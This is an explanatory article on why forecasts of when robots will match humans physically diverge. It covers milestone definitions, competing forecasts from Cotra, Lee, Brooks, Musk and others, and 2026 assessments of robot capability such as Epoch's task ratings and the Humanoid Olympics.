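# Why forecasts of when robots will match humans physically disagree

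## What would it mean for a robot to match a human physically?

Robots have worked in factories since the 1960s, mostly at narrow jobs such as welding and painting car bodies. People still do most other physical work, such as building, cleaning, cooking, repairs, nursing and carrying parcels upstairs. Several companies now make humanoid robots, which have a torso, two arms and usually two legs, though some have wheels instead. The companies hope to sell them for a large share of the work people still do. Some informed people expect robots to be able to do this work in a few years, others in half a century, and a few doubt they ever will.

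Forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are predicting different events. A robot matches a human in some sense if it can fold one shirt on camera, if a hotel would rather pay for it than for a cleaner, or if a billion robots like it could keep industry running without human help. These events could be decades apart, so a date means little unless the forecaster says which one it refers to.

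### The parts of a robot

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and act physically on the world. This definition includes self-driving cars, drones and surgical instruments, but the debate about matching humans is mostly about manipulation, which means moving, holding, joining or reshaping objects with hands or grippers.

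An actuator, usually an electric motor with gears, moves each of a robot's joints. A small motor spins fast but pushes weakly, so the gears reduce its speed to increase its force, though they add weight and friction. Cameras and range-finders sense the surroundings, and gauges in the joints measure the robot's posture. Some robots also have tactile sensors, which measure contact, pressure, slip and vibration at the robot's surface.

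A robot hand has to fit actuators and sensors into a very small space. A plain gripper needs only two jaws and a motor, but fingers add more joints. In *The Universal Robot*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) described the hand he thought the most elegant of its day. It had three fingers with three controlled joints each, and could hold and turn a bolt or an egg.

A robot plugged into a cable can run indefinitely, but one that moves around a building has to carry its own energy supply. Moravec estimated that the lead-acid batteries needed for a day's driving made up about a third of a mobile robot's weight. Newer batteries are lighter, but a heavier robot still needs stronger actuators, which draw more power, and it does more damage if it falls on someone.

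Software connects the parts by running a loop many times a second. Each time, it reads the sensors, chooses the next movement and sends commands to the actuators. Timing matters because an arm has to stop at once when a person steps in front of it.

A human can also steer the robot remotely in place of its software (teleoperation). This gives a rough way to tell whether the robot's body or its software is the weak point. If a skilled operator can thread a cable through a wall with the robot's hands, the hands are good enough for that job and the software needs work. In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI-evaluation group METR, leans towards the "brains" as the bigger bottleneck, while the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the bodies are far from adequate too.

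### How people program robots

The oldest method is for an engineer to write out each position and movement by hand. The program then runs, in Moravec's summary, as step A, then B, then C. This works well on a production line, where every part arrives in the same place, but badly in a kitchen. Moravec imagined a robot that bangs its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef for Stroganoff. It would keep doing this until the owner found it another place to work or the manufacturer supplied a fix.

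Imitation learning replaces the written steps with examples. A person teleoperates the robot through a task many times, and a computer records each attempt as an "episode": what the robot sensed, how it moved and the outcome. Training then adjusts a neural network until, given the recorded camera images and joint positions, it outputs roughly the movement the person made. The network then controls the robot without the person. The main weakness is that a small error can take the robot into a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, where the network has no similar example to draw on. Developers try to reduce this problem with robot foundation models, which are neural networks trained first on broad data from many tasks and then adapted to particular ones.

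In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error rather than from demonstrations. Engineers write a score for success, the robot tries many variations, and the training program makes the choices that scored well more likely next time. Moravec sketched a simple version in which each step of the program has several weighted alternatives. A collision triggers a "pain" signal that lowers the weights of recent choices, and a task done efficiently triggers a "pleasure" signal that raises them, so a robot working in a cramped kitchen might gradually switch to chopping with its other hand. Real trials are slow and break things, so engineers run many of them in simulation, as Moravec also expected. But according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, simulations often fail to reproduce the complexity of real places, and their users have to calibrate them against a lot of real data.

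### Moravec's paradox

Computers were good at chess long before any robot could reliably set up the board. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers at an adult level, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The idea that tasks hard for humans can be easy for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

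Moravec's 1991 paper recounts that by 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. When researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Moravec attributed this gap to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and competition has organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. People don't notice these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and humans are "not very good at it" in absolute terms.

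He compared the retina with computer-vision programs and estimated that matching a retina takes about a billion calculations a second, and matching a whole brain about ten trillion. An ordinary computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

These estimates are rough, and the evolutionary story is an explanation after the fact. We can't use it to measure how hard a particular task is, let alone to predict when robots will manage it. Moravec expected growing computer power to close the gap in stages over about half a century, but he thought robots lacked more than computing power. He wrote that a robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen would need a vast stock of prior knowledge, down to the force it takes to turn a tap.

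The paradox also applies among physical skills. Lee observes that dancing is difficult for people but fairly easy for robots, whereas picking something up without crushing it is hard for robots because the force has to be exactly right. A robot's ability to do a backflip is therefore poor evidence of dexterity, meaning manipulation that needs fine control of fingers, force and contact.

### A ladder of milestones

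In forecasting, a milestone is a precisely described event whose date someone is estimating. Seven milestones cover most of what people mean by robots matching humans. Unloading a dishwasher will serve as the example.

| Milestone | What has to be true | The dishwasher |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | A robot does the task once | One machine unloaded on camera, after an unknown number of failures |
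| Reliable performance of one task | It succeeds nearly every time under the same conditions | The same kitchen, every day, with hardly a broken plate |
| Transfer | It succeeds with objects and in places absent from its training data | A stranger's kitchen and unfamiliar crockery |
| Paid deployment | A customer pays for the work and keeps paying | A restaurant renews the contract |
| Cost parity | The full cost per unit of work is no higher than a worker's | The restaurant chooses the robot on price |
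| A stock of many millions | Factories have built the robots and somebody maintains them | Most restaurants that want one have one |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and machines maintain and expand themselves without human labour | No diners; the robots run mines and power stations |

A robot that can demonstrate a job may still be far from doing it reliably. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors. It will complete the whole job without a mistake in only 37% of attempts (0.99^100). To do so in 99% of attempts, it must get each step right about 99.99% of the time. Lee recalls that the self-driving company Waymo was handling 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that observers who tried to extrapolate found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

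Transfer is where staging matters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, complains that the "homes" in humanoid robot videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people about. Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, so he has some standing to complain. (He also runs a robotics company now, and humanoids compete for the same customers' attention.)

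Paid deployment can hide a lot of human labour. Brooks counts at least three people in every food delivery by robot: one loads it, the customer unloads it, and a remote operator stands by in case of trouble. Deployment can also come before transfer. Welding robots were used commercially for decades without handling unfamiliar objects, so the order in the table fits a general-purpose robot better than a specialised one.

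Cost parity depends less on a robot's purchase price than on that price divided by the hours it works before wearing out. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports average selling prices for humanoids as high as $200,000 in 2024. At that price, the purchase cost is $10 an hour if the robot lasts 20,000 working hours, about ten years of full-time work, but $100 an hour if it lasts only 2,000. Electricity, repairs and supervision are extra.

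Building one robot that meets all these conditions is different from building many. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the point that even if robots could soon do most manual tasks, they would still be physical objects that can't be copied like software. But a large stock of robots does not strictly require human-level hands. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with features such as bigger knobs.

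### How the definitions in use differ

People often cite forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in arguments about robots, but whether those forecasts are relevant depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by Cotra in a January 2026 post). Plumbing is economically valuable work, but the definition doesn't make clear whether it counts or how to weigh it against accountancy.

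The panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more explicitly. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in "every primarily non-physical occupation", and running it must cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor". Panellists forecast when a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the same post defines the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but both definitions exclude physical work. This AGI could therefore arrive on schedule even if robotics made no further progress. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) describes that sort of world, in which computers handle most of the information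 work while humans still do construction, repair, cleaning and transport.

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, includes a robot in its question about the first general AI system. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* (15 March 2026) reproduces the criteria, which require a single unified software system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and score at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions. "When equipped with appropriate actuators", the system must also be able to "satisfactorily assemble" a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, from human-readable instructions.

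Fitting the small parts of a model car together is a real test of dexterity, but this is the least demanding of the standards because "a single demonstration" suffices. The criterion sets no price and no number of robots, and the phrase about appropriate actuators allows hardware suited to the job. Since one system must meet every criterion, the date Metaculus publishes is for meeting all of them together. Forecasters might expect a robot to assemble the model car years earlier, and the published date would not show it.

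Cotra's own milestone is at the other extreme. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human died. With anything like today's technology, she writes, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations to run them. The AIs would also need to find substitutes as materials ran short.

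This milestone requires AI systems to do the work, as well as be able to do it. If they could operate every power station but people still did the work, Cotra would not count the milestone as reached. She thinks the distinction will matter little in practice, because she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Lee estimates that going from a working human-equivalent prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. So even if they agreed on when the earlier milestones would be reached, they would disagree about how long the last step takes.

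Cotra concedes that full self-sufficiency comes late, and she proposes weaker versions that count how many people the AIs would still need. She guesses that today they would need tens of millions. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the same progression into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then fully autonomous robot factories replace them, and nanotechnology follows. Cotra thinks it plausible that some small, self-replicating, partly biological technology could make AIs self-sufficient before humanoid robots do, in which case they would skip several of the intermediate stages.

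### One view, three dates

Suppose an engineer in late 2026 thinks robot software is improving so fast that some robot will assemble the model Ferrari once, in front of judges, in 2029 (the numbers here are invented). She expects reliability, transfer and durable hands to take longer, and predicts that a robot will be able to do most manual jobs in unfamiliar buildings, for what a worker costs, in 2038. She expects factories to make 10,000 of these robots in the first year and double their output every year after that.

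After *n* years the factories have built 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots. That is about 82 million at the end of 2050 and 164 million at the end of 2051, so the stock passes 100 million during 2051. Wear reduces the stock only slightly while output doubles each year. If every robot lasted just five years, about 3% of all those built would have been scrapped.

If asked when robots will match humans, she could truthfully answer 2029, 2038 or 2051, depending on what "match" means. She would agree with a colleague who gave 2051 as the date for the stock. She would differ by nine years from one who gave 2029 for cost parity, which she expects in 2038, although a reader who saw only her first date would think they agreed. If she came to believe that output would double every two years instead of every year, only her last date would change, moving to 2062.

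Forecasters also give different dates for different milestones. Brooks does not expect a first product based on a robot that can get around almost any American home before 2030, or a second before 2035. He now thinks even those dates may be too early, because nobody has shown the ability in a laboratory. Lee, as Cotra recounts his position, would not be surprised to see AI with the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but his median for self-sufficient AI is fifty years away. He thinks an AI could in principle run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a sensible cost.

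## How far apart are the forecasts, and how have earlier ones fared?

Cotra and Lee forecast the same event, self-sufficient AI, so definitions can't explain the gap between them. In their debate, Cotra says it is more likely than not within 10 years and could well come sooner. Lee, whose median is fifty years, puts the chance of it within 20 years below 10% and the chance that it never comes at 10 or 20%.

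Lee and Cotra also seem to disagree about how much of the work can happen at once. Lee adds a decade or two of mass production to the wait for a good enough prototype, which sets a minimum on the total time. If self-sufficient AI had the same chance of arriving each year, a fifty-year median would imply a 24% chance within twenty years (1 − 0.5^(20/50)). Lee gives less than half of that, perhaps because he expects the steps to happen in sequence. Cotra expects much of the work to overlap. For her ten-year figure, she assumes that companies automate physical tasks and software in parallel, and that AI systems become far more intelligent in the meantime.

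Lee became cautious partly because he had gotten a forecast wrong. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's sidewalk delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but its robots are not everywhere, and Lee says he doesn't know exactly why.

### The forecasts side by side

Most other forecasts concern easier milestones. Elon Musk's are about Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla. He gave dates on an earnings call on 21 October 2026, which 胡 (2026) reported in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was talking about factories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made his prediction in an Oxford lecture quoted in *Why People Hate Humanoid Robots*. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of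 Physical Intelligence, which builds robot foundation models, was interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*.

Two of the estimates come from groups. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* pools the answers of 112 forecasters, and Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports a vote among about 3,000 people at a robotics conference in China. Brooks's entry comes from a short list of predictions he first made in March 2025 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*.

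| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | October 2026 | Tesla delivers Optimus to other companies | Around the end of 2027 |
| Jack Clark | 2026 | Two-legged robots begin useful work alongside tradespeople | By April 2028 |
| Jensen Huang | March 2025 | Wide use of humanoids in factories | "A few-years-away problem" |
| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video costs under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 |
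| Sergey Levine | September 2025 | A robot runs a household by itself | Median of five years, so 2030 |
| Brooks | March 2025 | Robots in use have dexterity that bears comparison with human hands | Later than 2036 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not within 10 years |
| Conference vote | Reported in 2026 | Humanoids replace most human workers by 2050 | 80% voted no, and 90% after a debate |
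| Timothy B. Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% never |

Levine's 2030 forecast is less firm than it looks. He preferred to talk about when robots would start doing a job that people really want done, because from then on they could learn from their own work. He hoped that was one or two years off. He said a single-digit number of years was a reasonable estimate for a robot housekeeper if researchers were "a bit lucky" and everything went roughly to plan. Patel then said he would keep narrowing the range until he got a year, and Levine replied, "I think five is a good median."

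Within a few lines, Patel and Levine moved from an estimate of how long something takes if all goes well to a median, which is a different measure. Patel also suggested that a robot able to run a house could do most blue-collar work. Levine didn't endorse that. He declined to say what share of physical labour robots could do in five years, and he expected robots working with people to be more productive than either alone.

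The Metaculus question specifies a price, but its headline doesn't specify how well the robot must do the tasks it learns. The factors Metaculus lists as pushing the estimate up include uncertainty about the resolution criteria and the fact that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000. So the 74% probably reflects, in part, a judgement that a fairly unimpressive robot would count.

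Metaculus' separate *Laborers and Movers* page collects forecasts of how employment in those jobs will have changed from its 2025 level by 2027, 2030 and 2035. Three of its professional forecasters left comments. Nathan Metzger thinks it "nearly inevitable" that several companies will be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental and lists their energy use, speed, cost, perception and dexterity as problems. Yann Riviere points out that eliminating seven million jobs would take a lot of robots. Metzger and Riviere could easily both be right, since they are talking about different milestones.

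The conference vote in the table measures how many roboticists rejected the motion, not how likely they thought it was. A roboticist who put the chance at 45% would vote no, and so would one who put it at 1%, so an 80% no vote is different from a 20% probability. The motion was also as much about jobs as about machines. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who took part, told Nautilus that the no vote rose from 80% to 90% mainly because another panellist, Andra Keay, showed that US unemployment had stayed roughly constant through the arrival of cars, computers and mobile phones. Someone could accept that argument about jobs and still expect very capable robots by 2040.

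This vote conflicts less than it may seem with the huge numbers that banks publish. According to OODA Loop's *Why the humanoid workforce is running late*, Bank of America predicts a billion humanoids at work by 2050. Around three and a half billion people have jobs today, so a billion robots, each doing one person's work, would replace only a minority of workers.

### Brooks grades himself

Few people in this debate make dated predictions and later check them. Brooks has done so every January since 2018 and has promised to continue until 2050. He labels his predictions "NET" (no earlier than the given year), "BY" (by that year) or "NIML" (not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050). As the years pass, he marks each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

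He later added a fourth verdict, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened but companies have quietly changed what they promised, typically by keeping people in the loop. He uses it to claim he was right about predictions that a casual observer would mark wrong. That can be fair, but it gives him a lot of discretion in grading his own predictions.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and in the regrading he published in the middle of the year, reached these verdicts on the physical tasks:

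| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 "(I hope!)" | Open |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration so far; product dates "in real danger" |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
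| A robot carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration; in-use date correct, called 18 months early |

It is reasonable to judge the two 2028 predictions ahead of time, because a robot that nobody has convincingly demonstrated by mid-2026 is unlikely to be working in people's homes before 2028. But Brooks decides what counts as a demonstration. In January he wrote that a few laboratories had shown robots doing single elder-care tasks. By mid-year he was saying that nobody had a solid demonstration, "one that works again and again", of even one such task. Both statements can be true only if the laboratory robots were unreliable.

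He acknowledges making mistakes. He expected conversational agents with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, which he now considers too optimistic. He predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but did not foresee that it would be large language models. He was also surprised by the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year. Falcon 9 is a complicated physical machine, so his record does not simply show that hardware always develops more slowly than people hope.

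### What a correct "not before" is worth

All the physical predictions that Brooks has marked correct are of the "no earlier than" (NET) kind. A prediction of "NET 2028" is right whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2129, so it is a poor guide to when to expect the robot.

Suppose that in 2018 two forecasters had median dates of 2035 and 2070 for a robot that helps the elderly. The first might have given a 10% chance of it happening before 2028, and the second 1%. Both would have agreed with "NET 2028" (no earlier than 2028). If no such robot appears before 2028, the first forecaster gave that outcome 90% and the second gave it 99%, so the result favours the later forecast by a factor of only 1.1. Four independent results like this would still give a factor below 1.5. Brooks's results aren't independent, because progress in hands, balance and control of force would help with most of the tasks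 on his list.

Even a long wait may provide little evidence about whose forecast is better. If Cotra's probability of self-sufficient AI within ten years is exactly 50%, ten years without it would only double the odds in Lee's favour.

Brooks's record counts mainly against people who were confident of early dates. Someone who in 2018 gave a 90% chance of that elder-care robot before 2028 would have done about ten times worse than the forecaster with the 2070 median.

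Brooks's own dates don't imply a fifty-year wait either. The one "BY" date in the table is 2040, for dexterous hands being generally available, though he only hopes this will happen. His newer prediction is that the dexterity of humanoids in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" because of how companies train them and what their hands can sense. In January 2026 he added that it might improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic. So good robot hands could be on the market in the late 2030s without refuting him. In 2018 Brooks, a well-known sceptic, gave 2030 as the earliest date for an expensive home robot, and the same year is now the median forecast of Levine, an optimist, for a robot that runs a home.

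### Musk's dates for Optimus

In April 2024 Musk said that Optimus would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year. Three months later, according to Morris (2024) in *Tesla’s humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*, he changed the forecast to "genuinely useful" robots in low production for Tesla's own use in 2025 and, "hopefully", high production for other companies in 2026. He also predicted that Tesla would make 5,000 robots in 2025. The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon* said Tesla had probably missed that target, and New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* put the figure in the hundreds. The tracker comes from a firm that sells market research, so its count is only a rough guide. It also quotes Musk admitting in January 2026 that the robots in Tesla's factories were there mainly for learning and collecting data.

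Tesla kept one promise, which was to start its first production line before the end of 2026. On 21 October it announced that the line, in Fremont, California, was running. In April, Musk had been aiming for late July or August, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) noted that Tesla gave no price or count of robots built, and that the first ones will go to an internal programme to gather training data before they do any productive work.

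Tesla now plans to deliver its Optimus robots to other companies around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk attributed the delay to the robot's hands, durability and AI.

Tesla's promised date has slipped, but by less than the time that has passed. It was 29 months away in July 2024 (the end of 2026) and 14 months away in October 2026 (the end of 2027). It therefore came 15 months closer in 27 months, and at that rate deliveries would begin in late 2028. Two points make a very weak trend, and this one makes Tesla's progress look better than it was, because the old promise was for high production and the new one is only for first deliveries. But a reader who corrects Musk's forecast this way ends up with a date only about a year later than his, which is still far from Lee's.

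Reporters sometimes state Musk's dates more boldly than he did. According to 胡, Musk said on the October call that Fremont would need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports the same call as an aim of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, which changes an earliest date ("NET" in Brooks's notation) into a deadline ("BY").

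### Researchers were too slow on legs and too fast on fingers

Musk and Brooks are unusual, so a survey gives a better idea of what the field as a whole expected. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, and published the answers as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Three of the tasks were physical. The median answers were about 2022 for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, about 2024 for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised hardware, and about 2028 for a two-legged robot beating the fastest humans in a 5 km race through city streets.

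The running forecast now looks too cautious, if anything. The researchers forecast 2028 for the race in the survey, but Goldberg told Nautilus in 2026 that robots can run a half marathon, which is four times as long, faster than a human. He didn't say how fast a human he meant, and a half marathon is not a direct test of the forecast.

The forecasts were less accurate for tasks that need hands. Physical Intelligence had robots folding laundry by September 2025, three years after the median date, and Levine presented this as a check on the company's basic methods. Folding a T-shirt on camera doesn't show that a robot can fold a pile of mixed clothes as fast as a shop employee. The LEGO date has probably also passed without success, since Goldberg says that humanoids still can't tie a sneaker or chop vegetables, and a large LEGO set takes a lot of dexterity.

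Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the errors run in the direction Moravec's paradox would suggest. They are also a reason to distrust any single correction for optimism or pessimism, since experts were too cautious about the race, and assuming the same about the LEGO would have been badly wrong.

### Who gains from which forecast?

Most of the people giving early dates have a commercial interest in robots. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Optimus could eventually bring in more than $10 trillion in revenue, according to Fortune's summary of the call (2025). Tesla's profit for the third quarter of 2026 was 43% lower than a year earlier, partly because of its spending on AI and Optimus, and shareholders will tolerate the drop more readily if they believe the robots are close. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and Levine's company needs investors and staff. The podcast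 also had some interest, since one of its sponsors sells robot training data.

Robotics companies raised $40.7 billion in 2025, or 9% of all venture capital, according to Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist who doubts that robots will have a sudden "ChatGPT moment". Founders who tell investors that their product is twenty years away are unlikely to raise much of this money.

Gloomy forecasts from people selling the robots are informative. In his January scorecard, Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article from December 2025 in which the heads of several humanoid companies played down their own industry. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. Musk himself predicted an "agonizingly slow" start for Optimus (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*). His admission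 deserves a bit less credit than theirs, because a slow start does him little harm as long as investors still believe in the trillions.

Critics have commercial interests too. Brooks's present company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots that a worker can grab and steer by a handle, so it benefits from his forecast that walking humanoids will stay clumsy and dangerous. He also urges venture capitalists to fund specialised grippers and elder-care machines instead of humanoids. But he is unlikely to be prejudiced against humanoids as such, since he began building them at MIT in 1992 and his previous company sold thousands of robots with a human-like upper body. He has also pointed to a slide from 1998 that he says contains much the same sales pitch humanoid companies use today.

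Academic roboticists need the public to take their field seriously, but they could lose funding if a bubble burst. Nautilus asked Goldberg whether this gave the 3,000 voters a shared blind spot. He said it didn't, and that they know what the machines can't do. They surely do, but it doesn't follow that they know what the machines will be unable to do in 2050. The incentive to sound sober may influence their answers to that question. A distant date is also safe to give, because hardly anyone will be around to criticize the forecasters if it's wrong.

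Forecasters' incentives affect the dates they give more than the observations they base them on. Brooks says no robot can reliably help an old person out of bed, and a company could publicly prove him wrong by showing one that does it all week. In October 2026, Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks it had not been programmed for would appear within a month or two.

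## What can robots do in 2026?

Company videos of robots usually leave out the failures. To get a fuller picture, Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, written for the research group Epoch AI, rated how well the best available robot could do each of 14 tasks in February 2026. They considered only robots that sense their surroundings, decide and act without human control. That excludes teleoperated machines and also most factory robots, which follow a script. The robot could have any shape, so both humanoids and arms bolted to the floor were eligible.

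Each task on the list had to matter economically, use skills needed elsewhere, and have been attempted by robots often enough to allow a judgement. The last criterion probably makes the list easier than physical work as a whole. None of the tasks involves plumbing, roofing or lifting a patient out of bed.

Each task went into one of five categories. At the "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means that they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. A task is "validated in lab" once robots can do most of it fairly reliably in controlled conditions. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a limited area or role, and "production deployment" means commercial use of proven value. These are ten of the 14 verdicts:

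| Task | Verdict, February 2026 | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect things underwater | Production deployment | No published rate, but years of commercial use | Not compared with divers |
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Over 99%, according to roboticists | Close to human |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | High, though wheeled robots sometimes get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels |
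| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | 95% over one hour | 4 times slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | 5 times slower on towels, at least 10 on jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow; companies speed up the videos as much as tenfold |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | 100% for four rigid connectors, outside a PC case | 27 seconds per connector |
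| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Unclear | About half human speed on single dishes |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One robot positions one type of plank | Not measured |

Robots are best at moving around, because small errors in position rarely matter. A robot can cross a room 10 cm off course, but it will miss a glass if its hand is off by that much. Among manipulation tasks, warehouse picking is the exception: it works because the owner can design the building around the robot. For example, Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item.

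Robots are still a long way from doing the two tasks at the bottom of the table. The furniture robot, built at Berkeley, holds planks in place while a person drives in all the screws. Robot arms grill meat for a chef with two Michelin stars, but people peel and cut the ingredients first, and no general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad. Progress on cable insertion is less clear. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. If so, CATL has solved a notoriously difficult problem, but in a factory, where the sockets are much easier to reach than those inside a PC.

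Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. They don't consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours a week, or 3.5 times a 40-hour job, so a robot could match a worker's weekly output if it were 3 times slower, but not if it were 10 times slower. Speed matters less at home, where a robot can fold the washing while its owner is out.

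The verdict on laundry went out of date within two weeks, and laundry now fits the pilot category better. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a Weave Robotics laundry robot running a Physical Intelligence model worked at a real cleaning business and needed no help 92% of the time. The other 8% comes to about five minutes of human help an hour, so one remote helper could look after a dozen such robots if they never needed help at the same moment. The same model packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. Packing orders is a different task from sorting packages, but the result suggests that robots are close to a pilot in sorting too.

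Robots have improved less at cooking. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* describes a later model whose success rate with an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving their instructions. Levine says that people still can't just tell it to make toast and have to talk it through the steps.

### The Humanoid Olympics

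In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, formerly of Google X, published a challenge called *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Beijing had just held its first World Humanoid Robot Games, which disappointed him because people want robots to do their chores. Videos of robots folding shirts didn't convince him that robots would soon do chores, because a robot can fold a shirt with simple open-and-close grippers, no sense of touch, and errors of 1 to 3 cm. Holson looked for tasks that would need more than this and filmed himself doing them.

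He set 15 tasks in five events. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do the task by itself, in an uncut video at normal speed, in no more than ten times Holson's own time. The position in January 2026 was as follows:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
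| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: done | Use a dog-poop bag: done | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October by getting through the round-knob door in 18 seconds, and Sunday Robotics rolled the socks. Physical Intelligence did the other ten on 22 December, about three and a half months after Holson set them. It also peeled an orange, but with a metal tool, which broke the rules. News reports that credit the company with 11 tasks include the orange.

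Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company adapted its existing robot foundation model to each task by imitation learning, using under nine hours of data for most tasks. The company adapted an ordinary vision-language model (one trained on images and text but not on robot data) in the same way. This model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, while the robot model got 72% of the way. Pretraining on robot data clearly accounted for much of the robot model's performance.

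The robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts, though, and the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. Holson's rules required a single success. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only a 4% chance of five in a row. The medals therefore show that the robots reached the first milestone, one demonstration, but provide very little evidence about the second, reliability.

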